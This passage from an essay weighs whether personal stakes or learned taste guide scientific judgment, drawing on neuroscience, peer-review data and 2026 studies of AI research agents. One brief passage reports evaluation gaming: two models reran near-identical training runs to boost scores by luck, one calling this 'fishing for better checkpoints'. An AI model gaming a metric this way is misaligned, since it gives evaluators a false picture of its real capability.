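Some brain injuries seem to leave reasoning intact while weakening the feelings that normally go with a choice. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man whose tumour operation had cost him much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. He still did very well on intelligence tests and could reason about social problems, but he went bankrupt, couldn't keep a job and divorced twice.

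Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes another such patient, who had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. He spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, he simply agreed. Like Dennett's third robot, he could produce endless considerations but could not dismiss them.

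Damasio's explanation is the somatic-marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and a trace of that reaction returns when a similar option comes up. This lets people drop many options before they start to reason. Patients with this injury don't get the reaction, so they start reasoning with every option still under consideration.

The best-known evidence comes from a gambling task that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players pick cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties are so large that ten cards lose $250 overall. The other two pay only $50 a card, but ten cards gain $250 overall. Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, whereas the patients kept going back to the bad ones. In 1997 the same group reported that healthy players, but not the patients, began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad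 deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. They asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed bodily signals. Another criticism bears more directly on changed conditions. The bad decks begin with several large wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and the patients did as well as healthy players. The patients had apparently struggled with the original order because they had to give up a preference for decks that had started losing.

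The patients' failure when the old lesson no longer held doesn't support the stakes view, because they had as much to lose as anyone, as their bankruptcies and divorces show. They lacked a working response to bad results. Di Paolo's robots apparently had such a response, with nothing at stake.

### Animals in evolutionary traps

Healthy animals also misjudge changed environments. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a cue that once led animals to good choices leads them to bad ones after a sudden change, often one caused by people. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The glass was brown and shiny, with small bumps that reflected light similarly to a female's wing cases. Ants were attacking one male on a bottle, and a dead male lay a few centimetres away.

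Newly hatched sea turtles find the water at night by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually over the sea. Near street lamps or hotels, many crawl inland and die of exhaustion or are run over by cars.

These animals maintain themselves and can die, so they meet the stakes view's conditions. Jaeger and colleagues never said that organisms always judge correctly. A defender can add that beetles learn very little, and that a more flexible animal might notice its mistake. But a beetle has as much to lose as a flexible animal, so the difference would come from the ability to learn. Natural selection may eventually correct the beetles, because males that prefer bottles leave no offspring, but this happens over generations and doesn't help the individual male.

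The traps resemble KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, because in both cases a shortcut worked in nearly every situation that shaped it and failed in one that rarely came up. The beetle also, in a way, borrowed its sense of what matters from ancestors that never encountered a bottle.

### What stakes could add

Hunger, pain and illness are signs that something is wrong, and an agent in an unfamiliar domain needs such signs to stop relying on its old rules. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat stress as a signal that an agent's model of the world or its behaviour needs revising, with severe stress prompting deeper revision. But a falling accuracy score can provide the same signal in a system with nothing at stake. The signal also has to come in time, which it presumably doesn't for a turtle crawling towards a hotel.

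Having something to lose may also motivate an agent to keep checking. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention simulated agents that could observe a partner's needs but didn't help until those needs became part of their own drive. Caring evidently changed what they did with the information. Whether caring more improves judgment is less clear. Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, and offered some of them more than a month's income for correct answers. The high stakes made students take 40 percent longer but improved their answers only slightly or not at all.

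Knowing that something is wrong does not tell an animal what is relevant, as John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed with rats in 1966. The rats drank flavoured water while a light flashed and a device clicked. The researchers then made some of them ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while those that had been shocked avoided the light and noise but not the flavour. All of them had learned that something was wrong, but an inherited tendency determined what they blamed. The tendency is sensible because food causes illness far more often than flashing lights do, but it comes from the experience of earlier rats.

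Suppose engineers powered the electrolyte agent from its own best battery cell, so that bad chemistry could shut it down. At very high pressure, it would have a strong reason to notice that its predictions were failing and to keep testing. When the film appeared in the fourth week, it would have an equally strong reason to throw the cell away, since a cell with 2 percent of its capacity left is no use to it.

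## How frontier scientists judge significance

A chemist's pay doesn't depend on the film either, and studying it would take time from work that she could be fairly sure of publishing. Yet scientists sometimes keep the ruined cell, and a few turn out to be right. An agent with nothing at stake can't do the same if scientists recognise a discovery because so much is at stake for them, but perhaps it can if they rely on taste they learned from teachers and earlier cases.

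Stakes could motivate a scientist to work harder, direct her attention to some problems and away from others, or make her judgment more accurate than that of an equally well-informed person who doesn't care. A machine can work hard without a motive, so the stakes view needs evidence about attention or accuracy.

### Passion as a guide to what matters

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case for passion in science. In *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research*, Polanyi (1958) argues that scientists care about only a tiny fraction of the facts they could know, and that they rely on passion to pick these out. When Johannes Kepler announced his third law of planetary motion, he wrote of indulging his "sacred fury". Polanyi thinks Kepler was also claiming, correctly, that these facts were of immense scientific interest. Without such passions, Polanyi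 warns, research would spread out into "a desert of trivialities". He also doubts that any formal procedure could replace them, since nobody can define scientific beauty dispassionately.

The FERMAT program's novelty score, which did hardly better than chance, led it into something like this desert. But Polanyi also holds that a passion can be wrong, because the discovery may lack the quality the passion responds to. In 1596, for example, Kepler was as thrilled by the idea that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit between the orbits of the planets as he was by his third law more than twenty years later. The solids fit only very roughly. His excitement kept him working on both ideas, but he couldn't use it to determine which one was true.

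Polanyi's intellectual passions also differ from the needs of a living cell. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* distinguishes them from appetites, which drive individuals towards their own satisfaction, whereas the passions produce results that people can share. But Polanyi sees a forerunner of these passions in chimpanzees that repeat a clever trick for fun. So defenders of the stakes view can say that scientific passion grew out of animal life, but they would still have to show that it depends on being able to die.

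Working scientists often describe strong feelings about their research but are wary of those feelings when they assess results. The microbiologist Roberto Kolter (2024), in *Asking a question*, calls the choice of questions deeply personal and urges people to pursue the ones they love, but also to examine from time to time why they love them. In *Spotlight on… Gabriella Campadelli-Fiume*, the virologist calls curiosity "our motivation and motor", but advises researchers to forget the hypothesis behind an experiment when they look at the data, so that they notice results that don't fit.

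Some of the passion is about winning. *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a memoir, describes scientists' obsession with being first. It suggests that being first probably changes little in the long run, since somebody else would probably have found the structure of DNA within a year or two of Watson and Crick. If so, the race affected who made the discovery and when. But that doesn't show that stakes were unnecessary, because everyone in the race had something to gain.

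### Taste passed on by teachers

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists learn to judge problems mainly from exemplars, which are solved problems that a field uses for training. For example, Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and then saw that a pendulum does much the same. Students who work through such cases learn to see resemblances that no rule states, and so learn which new problems are worth trying. This is close to the familiar-parts view, and it doesn't require students to have a stake in pendulums.

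The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found evidence that taste passes from person to person. Her *Scientific Elite* (1977) covers 92 Nobel laureates who did their prize-winning work in the United States, 48 of whom had worked under older laureates as students or junior colleagues. They told her that these teachers had taught them more about standards, including what makes a problem important, than about facts. But ambitious students look for the best laboratories, and laureates can nominate their former students for the prize, so teaching may explain only part of the pattern.

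The physicist Chen-Ning Yang, one such laureate, attributes taste to talent, family, early teachers, temperament and luck in *Conversation with Chen-Ning Yang*. He was lucky to meet two professors in wartime Kunming who steered him into fields that later became important.

Some scientists have tried to explain how they judge which problems matter. In a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming recalled asking the chemists at his lunch table what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, so he excluded time travel. An agent could apply that test without caring about the answer to the problem. Hamming also insisted on emotional commitment, but mostly for its effect on effort and attention, because a person absorbed in a problem keeps working on it unconsciously.

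In *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon complains that scientists rarely discuss the subject, so students choose problems that will get them into valued journals and then into jobs. He suggests that students ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth, so that they choose by interest alone, without regard to reputation, rivals or tenure.

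Interest may feel like a personal stake even if it comes from training. In a 1957 book on scientific research, excerpted by The Marginalian (2012), W. I. B. Beveridge compares taste in research to a writer's sense that a sentence is correct, which rarely requires analysing the grammar. Years of reading and writing are enough to explain that sense, without assuming that the writer has something to lose. A trained feeling could also let a scientist reject most options immediately, which Damasio's patients couldn't do.

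Researchers with similar training often differ in taste, though they might be expected to agree if taste comes from training. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. The cell biologist Timothy Mitchison had observed more generally in *A Question of Taste* (2013) that researchers differ in which problems they think are important and how they like to approach them.

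Kuhn's explanation was that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness but weigh them differently, as Gordan and Hilbert did. He thought this variety was useful, because if everyone followed the same rule, nobody would take up a new theory while it was still weak. Thousands of copies of one language model might lack that variety, even if their judgment is good.

### How careers shape the choice of problems

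Scientists' career stakes affect what they work on. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) examined about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts and treated any two chemicals in the same paper as linked. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links repeated earlier ones, 12.4 percent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times.

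The rarer choices brought more citations when they worked. A paper that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, one with a new link 11.00, and one with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who simply wants citations should multiply these figures by the chance that the project succeeds at all. The options are equally good if

p(new link) = (8.38 / 11.00) · p(repeat) ≈ 0.76 · p(repeat)

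p(new chemical) = (8.38 / 12.90) · p(repeat) ≈ 0.65 · p(repeat)

If 90 percent of the safe projects lead to a paper, the new-link projects have to succeed about 69 percent of the time, and the new-chemical projects about 58 percent, to be as good a bet for a career. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower, which would make repetition the better bet. They can't check this, because failed projects left no papers to count.

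Some scientists take risks anyway. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links between chemicals more often than other scientists. The most elite winners were especially likely to add new links within an established cluster of chemicals, which fits Uzzi's finding that hit papers are mostly conventional, with a few unusual pairings. Foster and colleagues suggest that the hope of a great success makes people take risks that ordinary rewards don't justify. This is evidence that stakes affect effort and attention. But prizes go to scientists whose risky work succeeded, so the pattern doesn't show that the winners could tell good risks from bad ones.

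The pressure to publish, however, can steer scientists toward incremental work. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* gives the example of a young researcher who favours incremental experiments because journals are more likely to accept them. Evans would reward whole groups, or fund people independently of their projects, so that scientists have less at stake in each project. A scientist quoted by Inside Science cautions that step-by-step progress is sometimes worth more than disruption, though he agrees that little truly innovative work survives a panel of 30 established researchers.

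Scientists' deaths provide something closer to an experiment. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars lived on. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more, by 8.6 percent on average in an earlier version of the paper. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers.

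When a star scientist dies, what outsiders risk by entering the field changes far more than what they know. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of money or journals to keep people out, so many outsiders had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a luminary. Fewer newcomers arrived, though, where the star's close collaborators controlled money or journals. The stakes for outsiders had therefore directed their attention away from questions that later readers found valuable. Highly cited work isn't always better, and the old agenda may have run its course. Even so, outsiders' fear for their careers seems unlikely to have helped them see what mattered.

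Experts can also have a reason not to look outside their own field. *Common sense*, an article on folk medicine, points out that a scientist who identifies a promising line of research there may endanger her funding and status.

### When two committees judge the same papers

Peer review offers a way to test accuracy, because reviewers usually have much less at stake in a paper than its authors do. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

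| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 26% | 23% |
| The same, if both had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed least about the best work. In 2021 one of them picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. (Chance alone would put about one on both, since 29 × 25 / 882 ≈ 0.8.)

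Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the paper's quality as reviewers in general see it, the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed leniency, the other two parts each accounted for almost exactly half of the remaining variation. Seven years later, they compared the scores with citation counts. The correlation was 0.05 among 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

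Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. The near-zero correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers partly reflects selection, since those papers all scored fairly high and so differed less. Citations also depend on fashion and on whether a famous conference accepted the paper, and not all of the thousands of busy reviewers are frontier scientists. Still, they are trained people judging work in their own field, and their learned taste seems to give them only rough guidance among the strongest papers.

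Researchers who submitted papers in 2021 had more at stake than the reviewers, since their careers depended on the papers, and they knew the work far better. Yet their median estimate of the chance of acceptance was about 70 percent, when the true rate was 26. Among those with one paper accepted and another rejected, about a third thought the rejected one was better. They may have been right, given how erratic the committees were. But co-authors ranking their joint papers also disagreed with one another about a third of the time, so at least some of them were wrong about papers in which they all had a stake.

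Scientific institutions generally treat a personal interest in a result as a risk. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, and medical trials hide from doctors which patients received the drug. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton listed disinterestedness among the norms of science. He thought scientists stay honest largely because rivals check their results, not because they are unusually selfless. Under this arrangement, scientists can be motivated by ambition while people who gain nothing from the result judge it. Cortes and Lawrence add that some disagreement among reviewers is healthy, because reviewers who consistently made the same errors would reject the same kind of paper every time.

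### Papers that waited decades

Sometimes a whole field overlooks an important paper. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for such cases with a score that they called the beauty coefficient. Imagine a graph of a paper's citations per year, with a straight line from its first year to its best one. The score adds up how far the citations fall below that line each year:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

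Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper with yearly citations of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 scores zero, while one with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40 scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between these sleepers and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition isn't a rare exception. One of the most extreme cases is Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on what physicists now call entanglement. The paper drew relatively few citations until the 1990s.

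It would be unfair to call this simply bad judgment, because much of the paper's later use came from quantum computing and quantum cryptography, which did not exist in 1935. Its first readers could not have predicted everything it would lead to from either stakes or taste. Prize committees deal with this problem by waiting. *Science and prizes* criticises them because a scientist may die before the wider community endorses her work and because the delay discourages people from taking risks.

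### The bacteria in the stomach

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed a blue line on the surface of a stomach biopsy. Under higher magnification, the line was a layer of curved bacteria. Most doctors believed nothing could live in stomach acid, and blamed ulcers on the acid and stress.

Other people had seen such bacteria. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron reported them in more than a third of the stomachs they examined. In 1954 Eddy Palmer found none in over a thousand biopsies, but he used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Doctors could then dismiss the earlier sightings as contamination. Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones photographed bacteria in ulcer patients in 1975, but the kind they grew was probably a contaminant.

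Warren had no more at stake in the slide than any other pathologist would have. He did have better material, because doctors with flexible endoscopes could now take fresh tissue from living patients, whereas bacteria quickly invade a stomach after death. He could also tell that the bacteria weren't contaminants, which would have been scattered, because they clung to the lining beneath the mucus and the cells under them were damaged. He recognized this through learned taste, but the belief that made other doctors ignore the bacteria was learned too. A language model trained on the medical literature of 1979 would have learned both the taste and the belief, and it is hard to say which would have influenced its output more.

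Warren collected cases for two years with little encouragement. In 1981 he was joined by Barry Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project and had no reputation in stomach medicine to protect. They failed to grow the bacteria from more than thirty patients' samples because the laboratory routinely threw plates away after two days. Over Easter in 1982, the staff left some plates for five days, long enough for the slow-growing bacteria to form colonies. The next year Australia's society of gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 submissions.

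Having something at stake does not ensure that a scientist is right. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach. This helped to persuade people, and he and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. But in 1892 Max von Pettenkofer, a celebrated German hygienist, had drunk a broth of cholera bacteria to show that they could not cause the disease by themselves. He had only mild symptoms and wrongly took this as proof. He had risked more than Marshall did, because cholera is far deadlier than an inflamed stomach.

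## Can AI systems learn research taste?

Warren noticed the bacteria because years of looking at slides had taught him what to look for. Research taste is the skill of judging which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing. If the familiar-parts view is right, a machine may be able to learn this skill from the record of what scientists have valued. Testing this requires a way to measure taste, and most measures so far rely on what other scientists went on to cite or publish.

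### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to use citations to teach a language model taste. They collected 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and about the same time, one with significantly more citations than the other. The model reads the title and abstract of each paper, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations.

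They call the training method reinforcement learning from community feedback. The model answers each question several times. A correct answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and training adjusts the weights according to each answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more probable. Training doesn't provide the scientists' reasons for preferring one paper, so the model has to find reasons that predict their choice.

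In the tests, the model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scored only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The table shows results for a model with 30 billion weights.

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| More citations, papers through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
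| Higher review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| More citations in mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| More citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model without this special training, scored 81.6 percent on the papers through 2024. General training evidently teaches a model a lot about what scientists cite, though GPT-5.4 may also have read later texts that mention those papers. The gains from special training persisted for papers published after the original model's release, which it can't have read. They also persisted, at 8 to 12 points, when both papers came from the same professor or were very close in topic, so the model was not relying only on famous names and fashionable subjects.

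The model's gains carried over less well to other fields. Training on computer science alone raised its accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 for training on all fields. For an older model of similar size, though, training on computer science alone helped almost as much as training on all fields. Physics was also not new to the model, since its earlier training presumably included plenty of it.

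Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to teach another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Scientific Thinker reads a paper and writes a group of possible follow-ups. The judge compares every idea in the group with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. An idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7.

After training, the larger version's ideas beat those of the original model 81.5 percent of the time. Three language models decided the winners, and nobody tested the ideas. Training with a judge that had not been trained on citations still raised the win rate to 73 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on the judge's citation training.

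### Whether a high score shows taste or conformity

A model can predict what scientists will cite without being able to tell whether they are right to cite it. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would be cited more than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer. That is a sensible way to forecast readership, but the same reasoning would apply to a mediocre paper on an optimisation algorithm.

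Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can expect, however late they come, but their training labels count only the citations it has received so far. A paper that waits decades for recognition, as Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's did, would be labelled the less impactful of its pair. Suppose one pair in fifty contains such a paper. A judge that recognised all of these papers would score two percentage points lower on accuracy than an otherwise identical judge that dismissed them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that early citations can miss influential papers.

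If people decide what research matters, an AI system isn't wrong to agree with them. But scientists also admire colleagues who are right before everyone else, and training the system to match people's judgments doesn't reward that.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with papers that scientists published between January and August 2026. To write the proposals, the agents searched the literature of four areas of computer science as it stood at the end of 2025.

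One of their scores measures how far proposals and papers cite the same earlier work. The other compares ideas in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer matches count for more, with a weight of

w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of the 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. In machine learning systems, p was 28 percent for problems and 4 percent for approaches, so a matching problem has a weight of 1.8 and a matching approach 4.6.

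On average, the agents reached about 26 percent of the human level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The papers' average score for ideas was only about 12 percent, so the agents scored roughly 2 percent.

The agents chose the same problems as people far more often than they chose the same approaches. For example, some language models consist of many sub-networks that the computer has to fetch from slower memory. One 2026 paper's solution was to retrain the part of the model that selects sub-networks to favour those it had just used. An agent instead proposed predicting which sub-networks a prompt would need and fetching them in advance. The agent's idea isn't bad just because it differs from the paper's.

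The comparison was also a little unfair to the agents. Someone who published a paper in August 2026 could have read that spring's papers, but the agents could not. Most groups of proposals were much smaller than the set of papers, though making some up to 17 times larger helped only slightly. None of the six models was a current flagship, so the best models might do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are small commercial models, and the other four (Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon) have openly available weights.

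Zhong and colleagues say that matching many human ideas does not necessarily mean good research, and their results support this. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest by far. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, and reviewers rated its proposals highest.

The expert review was meant to test whether proposals that matched no paper were overlooked opportunities. Eleven people with reviewing experience rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

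| | Proposals with a match | Papers with a match | Proposals without a match | Papers without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39 | 50 | 38 | 49 |
| Contribution | 45 | 53 | 45 | 55 |
| Feasibility | 66 | 74 | 61 | 76 |
| Expected success | 54 | 69 | 47 | 72 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker rather than overlooked. That is fair on average, but the weakness was mainly in whether the ideas would work. Reviewers rated the contribution of unmatched proposals as highly as that of matched ones.

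Reviewers are also most likely to rely on precedent when they rate expected success, because an unfamiliar approach has no record of working. They read abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract often reports that the method worked, which a proposal can't do. In 86 percent of their reviews of proposals, they guessed that an AI had written the text, which may have lowered their ratings. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so those ratings couldn't be checked against results.

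So the review only partly answers the conformity objection. The unmatched proposals are unlikely to have been mostly good ideas that the field had missed. But there were only 48 of them, and a few could have been excellent without looking promising to reviewers who share the field's assumptions. For example, the gastroenterologists who turned down Marshall's report might well have given it a low score for expected success.

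### Learning one researcher's taste

A community's taste is an average, and a good scientist may depart from it. Fan and colleagues, whose seven quantum researchers sometimes made opposite choices, tried to learn each person's taste separately. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality. It predicts that a researcher will prefer proposal A to proposal B if

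w · (s_A − s_B) + (adjustments for special cases) > 0

Here s_A and s_B are the two lists of scores, and w lists the weight the researcher gives each criterion. Suppose A scores one point higher on novelty and B scores one point higher on generality. A researcher who gives novelty more weight will choose A, and one who gives generality more weight will choose B.

The system starts from a general model of researchers and adjusts it after seeing 15 of an individual's choices. On ten further choices per person, it scored 69.3 percent, again counting only predictions that were right in both orders. A language model that was simply shown the 15 choices scored 47.9 percent. The general model scored 68.0 percent without adjustment, so the adjustment gained only about one of the 70 test choices. Fifteen examples may be too few, or the six criteria may leave out what makes a researcher's taste distinctive.

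When Fan and colleagues started from the citation-trained judge instead of their own general model, the score after adjustment was 64.4 percent. The difference is only three or four choices, so it is weak evidence that predicting citations is not quite the same skill as predicting what an expert wants to work on.

### What happens when someone tries the ideas

Chenglei Si and colleagues asked expert researchers to compare ideas from language models and from people, without telling them the source. The experts rated the models' ideas as more novel. When researchers carried out ideas from that study, the models' advantage disappeared, as Kanke recounts in *rTaste* (2026). So when people or language models rate written ideas, their ratings can be a poor guide to the ideas' value.

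Kanke tested whether models can tell which of their own experiments are worth running. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language processing. They proposed small experiments five at a time, predicted the results and ranked the experiments. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three language models assessed the outcomes.

The assessors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, so the models can evidently propose worthwhile work. They were less good at choosing among their own proposals. A model's first choice was the most valued of its five experiments 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the experiment it had written down first was the most valued about as often, and models tended to write down the obvious ones first.

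These results also show a sign of conformity. Language models that reviewed the experiments afterwards classed 126 of them as going beyond the original paper and not obvious. Of these, 58 percent were rated sound, valuable and new, compared with 42 percent of the rest. Yet when the six models ranked proposals without knowing whose they were, they put one of these unusual experiments first less often than if they had picked at random. The stronger models proposed most of the unusual experiments, which may explain part of the difference in quality. Every label came from a language model, so the study can't show whether human experts would have chosen better.

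*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new way to train a language model further after its initial training on text. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The method came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

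On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and over a similar training time it achieved only 15 percent. The method also seems to be copied from earlier ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that luck would raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In a related test by the company Prime Intellect, models differed widely in the experiments they chose, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

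The training data for two newer models probably included the human method, but the models still fell short of it. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that models have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out, so the failures aren't evidence about taste alone. But deciding whether a few bad results should end a project is partly a matter of taste. Fable 5.1 started to implement the human method, which works, and abandoned it after several negative experiments.

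Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined judgment over a whole project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing for a leading conference, and rejected both submissions with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

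The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other had to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data. It tried six measurements of its own design and found no benefit. It then concluded that no signal from inside the model would help, which Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap".

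The agent already knew of this objection because an AI reviewer had raised it. In both projects, the AI reviews contained many of the serious criticisms that the authors later made, but mixed them with numerous minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They had the relevant facts but did not recognise how much those facts mattered. Human precedent was plentiful here, since scientists have written a great deal about how to respond to reviewers.

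Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, but both models are older than the strongest ones Kanke tested. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgment or premature commitment. Defenders of the stakes view could also blame indifference, since both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

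### How to separate taste from conformity

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes the field as lacking clear signals for learning and evaluating taste. A better test would focus on cases where taste and conformity lead to different choices.

Researchers could collect 400 proposals, use a citation-trained judge to predict how well the community would receive each one, and carry out the 200 it rated lowest. They would need to define success in advance by a measure that doesn't depend on popularity, such as whether a new method beats existing ones. Before any results came in, the system would pick the 40 proposals it considered most promising.

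If 20 of the 200 succeeded, a random selection of 40 would include about four of them. The researchers should also count the successes among the 40 that the citation-trained judge ranks highest out of the 200. If the system's 40 picks included 12 successes and the judge's included five, conformity could not easily explain the difference. Scientists should also make their own picks, to show how hard the task is for people.

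Unless every proposal is carried out, an unpopular idea can fail simply because nobody tries it. Kanke did this with experiments that took less than an hour, but testing two hundred unpopular ideas in chemistry would cost far more. Kanke also suggests giving agents and human researchers the same limited budget to spend on experiments of their choice.

An easier way to test whether a model has learned more than conformity would be to use historical papers. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1980 and show it pairs of papers from the following years. In each pair, one paper would have been popular immediately and then forgotten, while the other went unrecognized for decades. A model that had learned only to conform should prefer the first. Later recognition is still a community's judgment, but the model could not have learned it from its training text unless later material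 had leaked in.

Neither test would settle what the electrolyte agent should do with the film. Tong and colleagues compare papers only within a field, so their judge never had to learn to weigh a better battery against a possible discovery in biology. The test with 400 proposals can't start without a measure of success, and there isn't one for the film.

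## What AI discoveries of 2026 show about choosing problems and choosing steps

When the film appears, the agent has to decide whether the film deserves a month of work. If it does, the agent must also decide what to measure first, which results to follow up and when to give up on an idea. The first decision is a choice of problem, and the others are choices of steps. Steps are easier to judge in one respect, because a step is relevant if it helps to solve the chosen problem. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which is good evidence about how they choose steps but much weaker evidence about how they would choose problems.

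### Relevance inside a proof

Suppose a proof needs 30 key steps, with 20 sensible options at each. There are then 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences, far too many for any computer to examine. If a system can narrow the 20 options to two, and the right one is always among them, only 2³⁰ sequences remain, or about a billion. Judging which options are relevant therefore eliminates almost all the sequences before the system checks any of them.

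A proof checker can't make these judgments. It can confirm that a lemma, a smaller result on the way to a larger one, is true. But most true lemmas lead nowhere, and the checker can't tell which ones are useful. A Go program learns who won after a few hundred moves, but a system working on an unsolved problem has no known solution to learn from, so it needs some sense of which partial results bring it closer to one. People's earlier attempts can help it only part of the way, because none of them solved the problem.

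### OpenAI's October release

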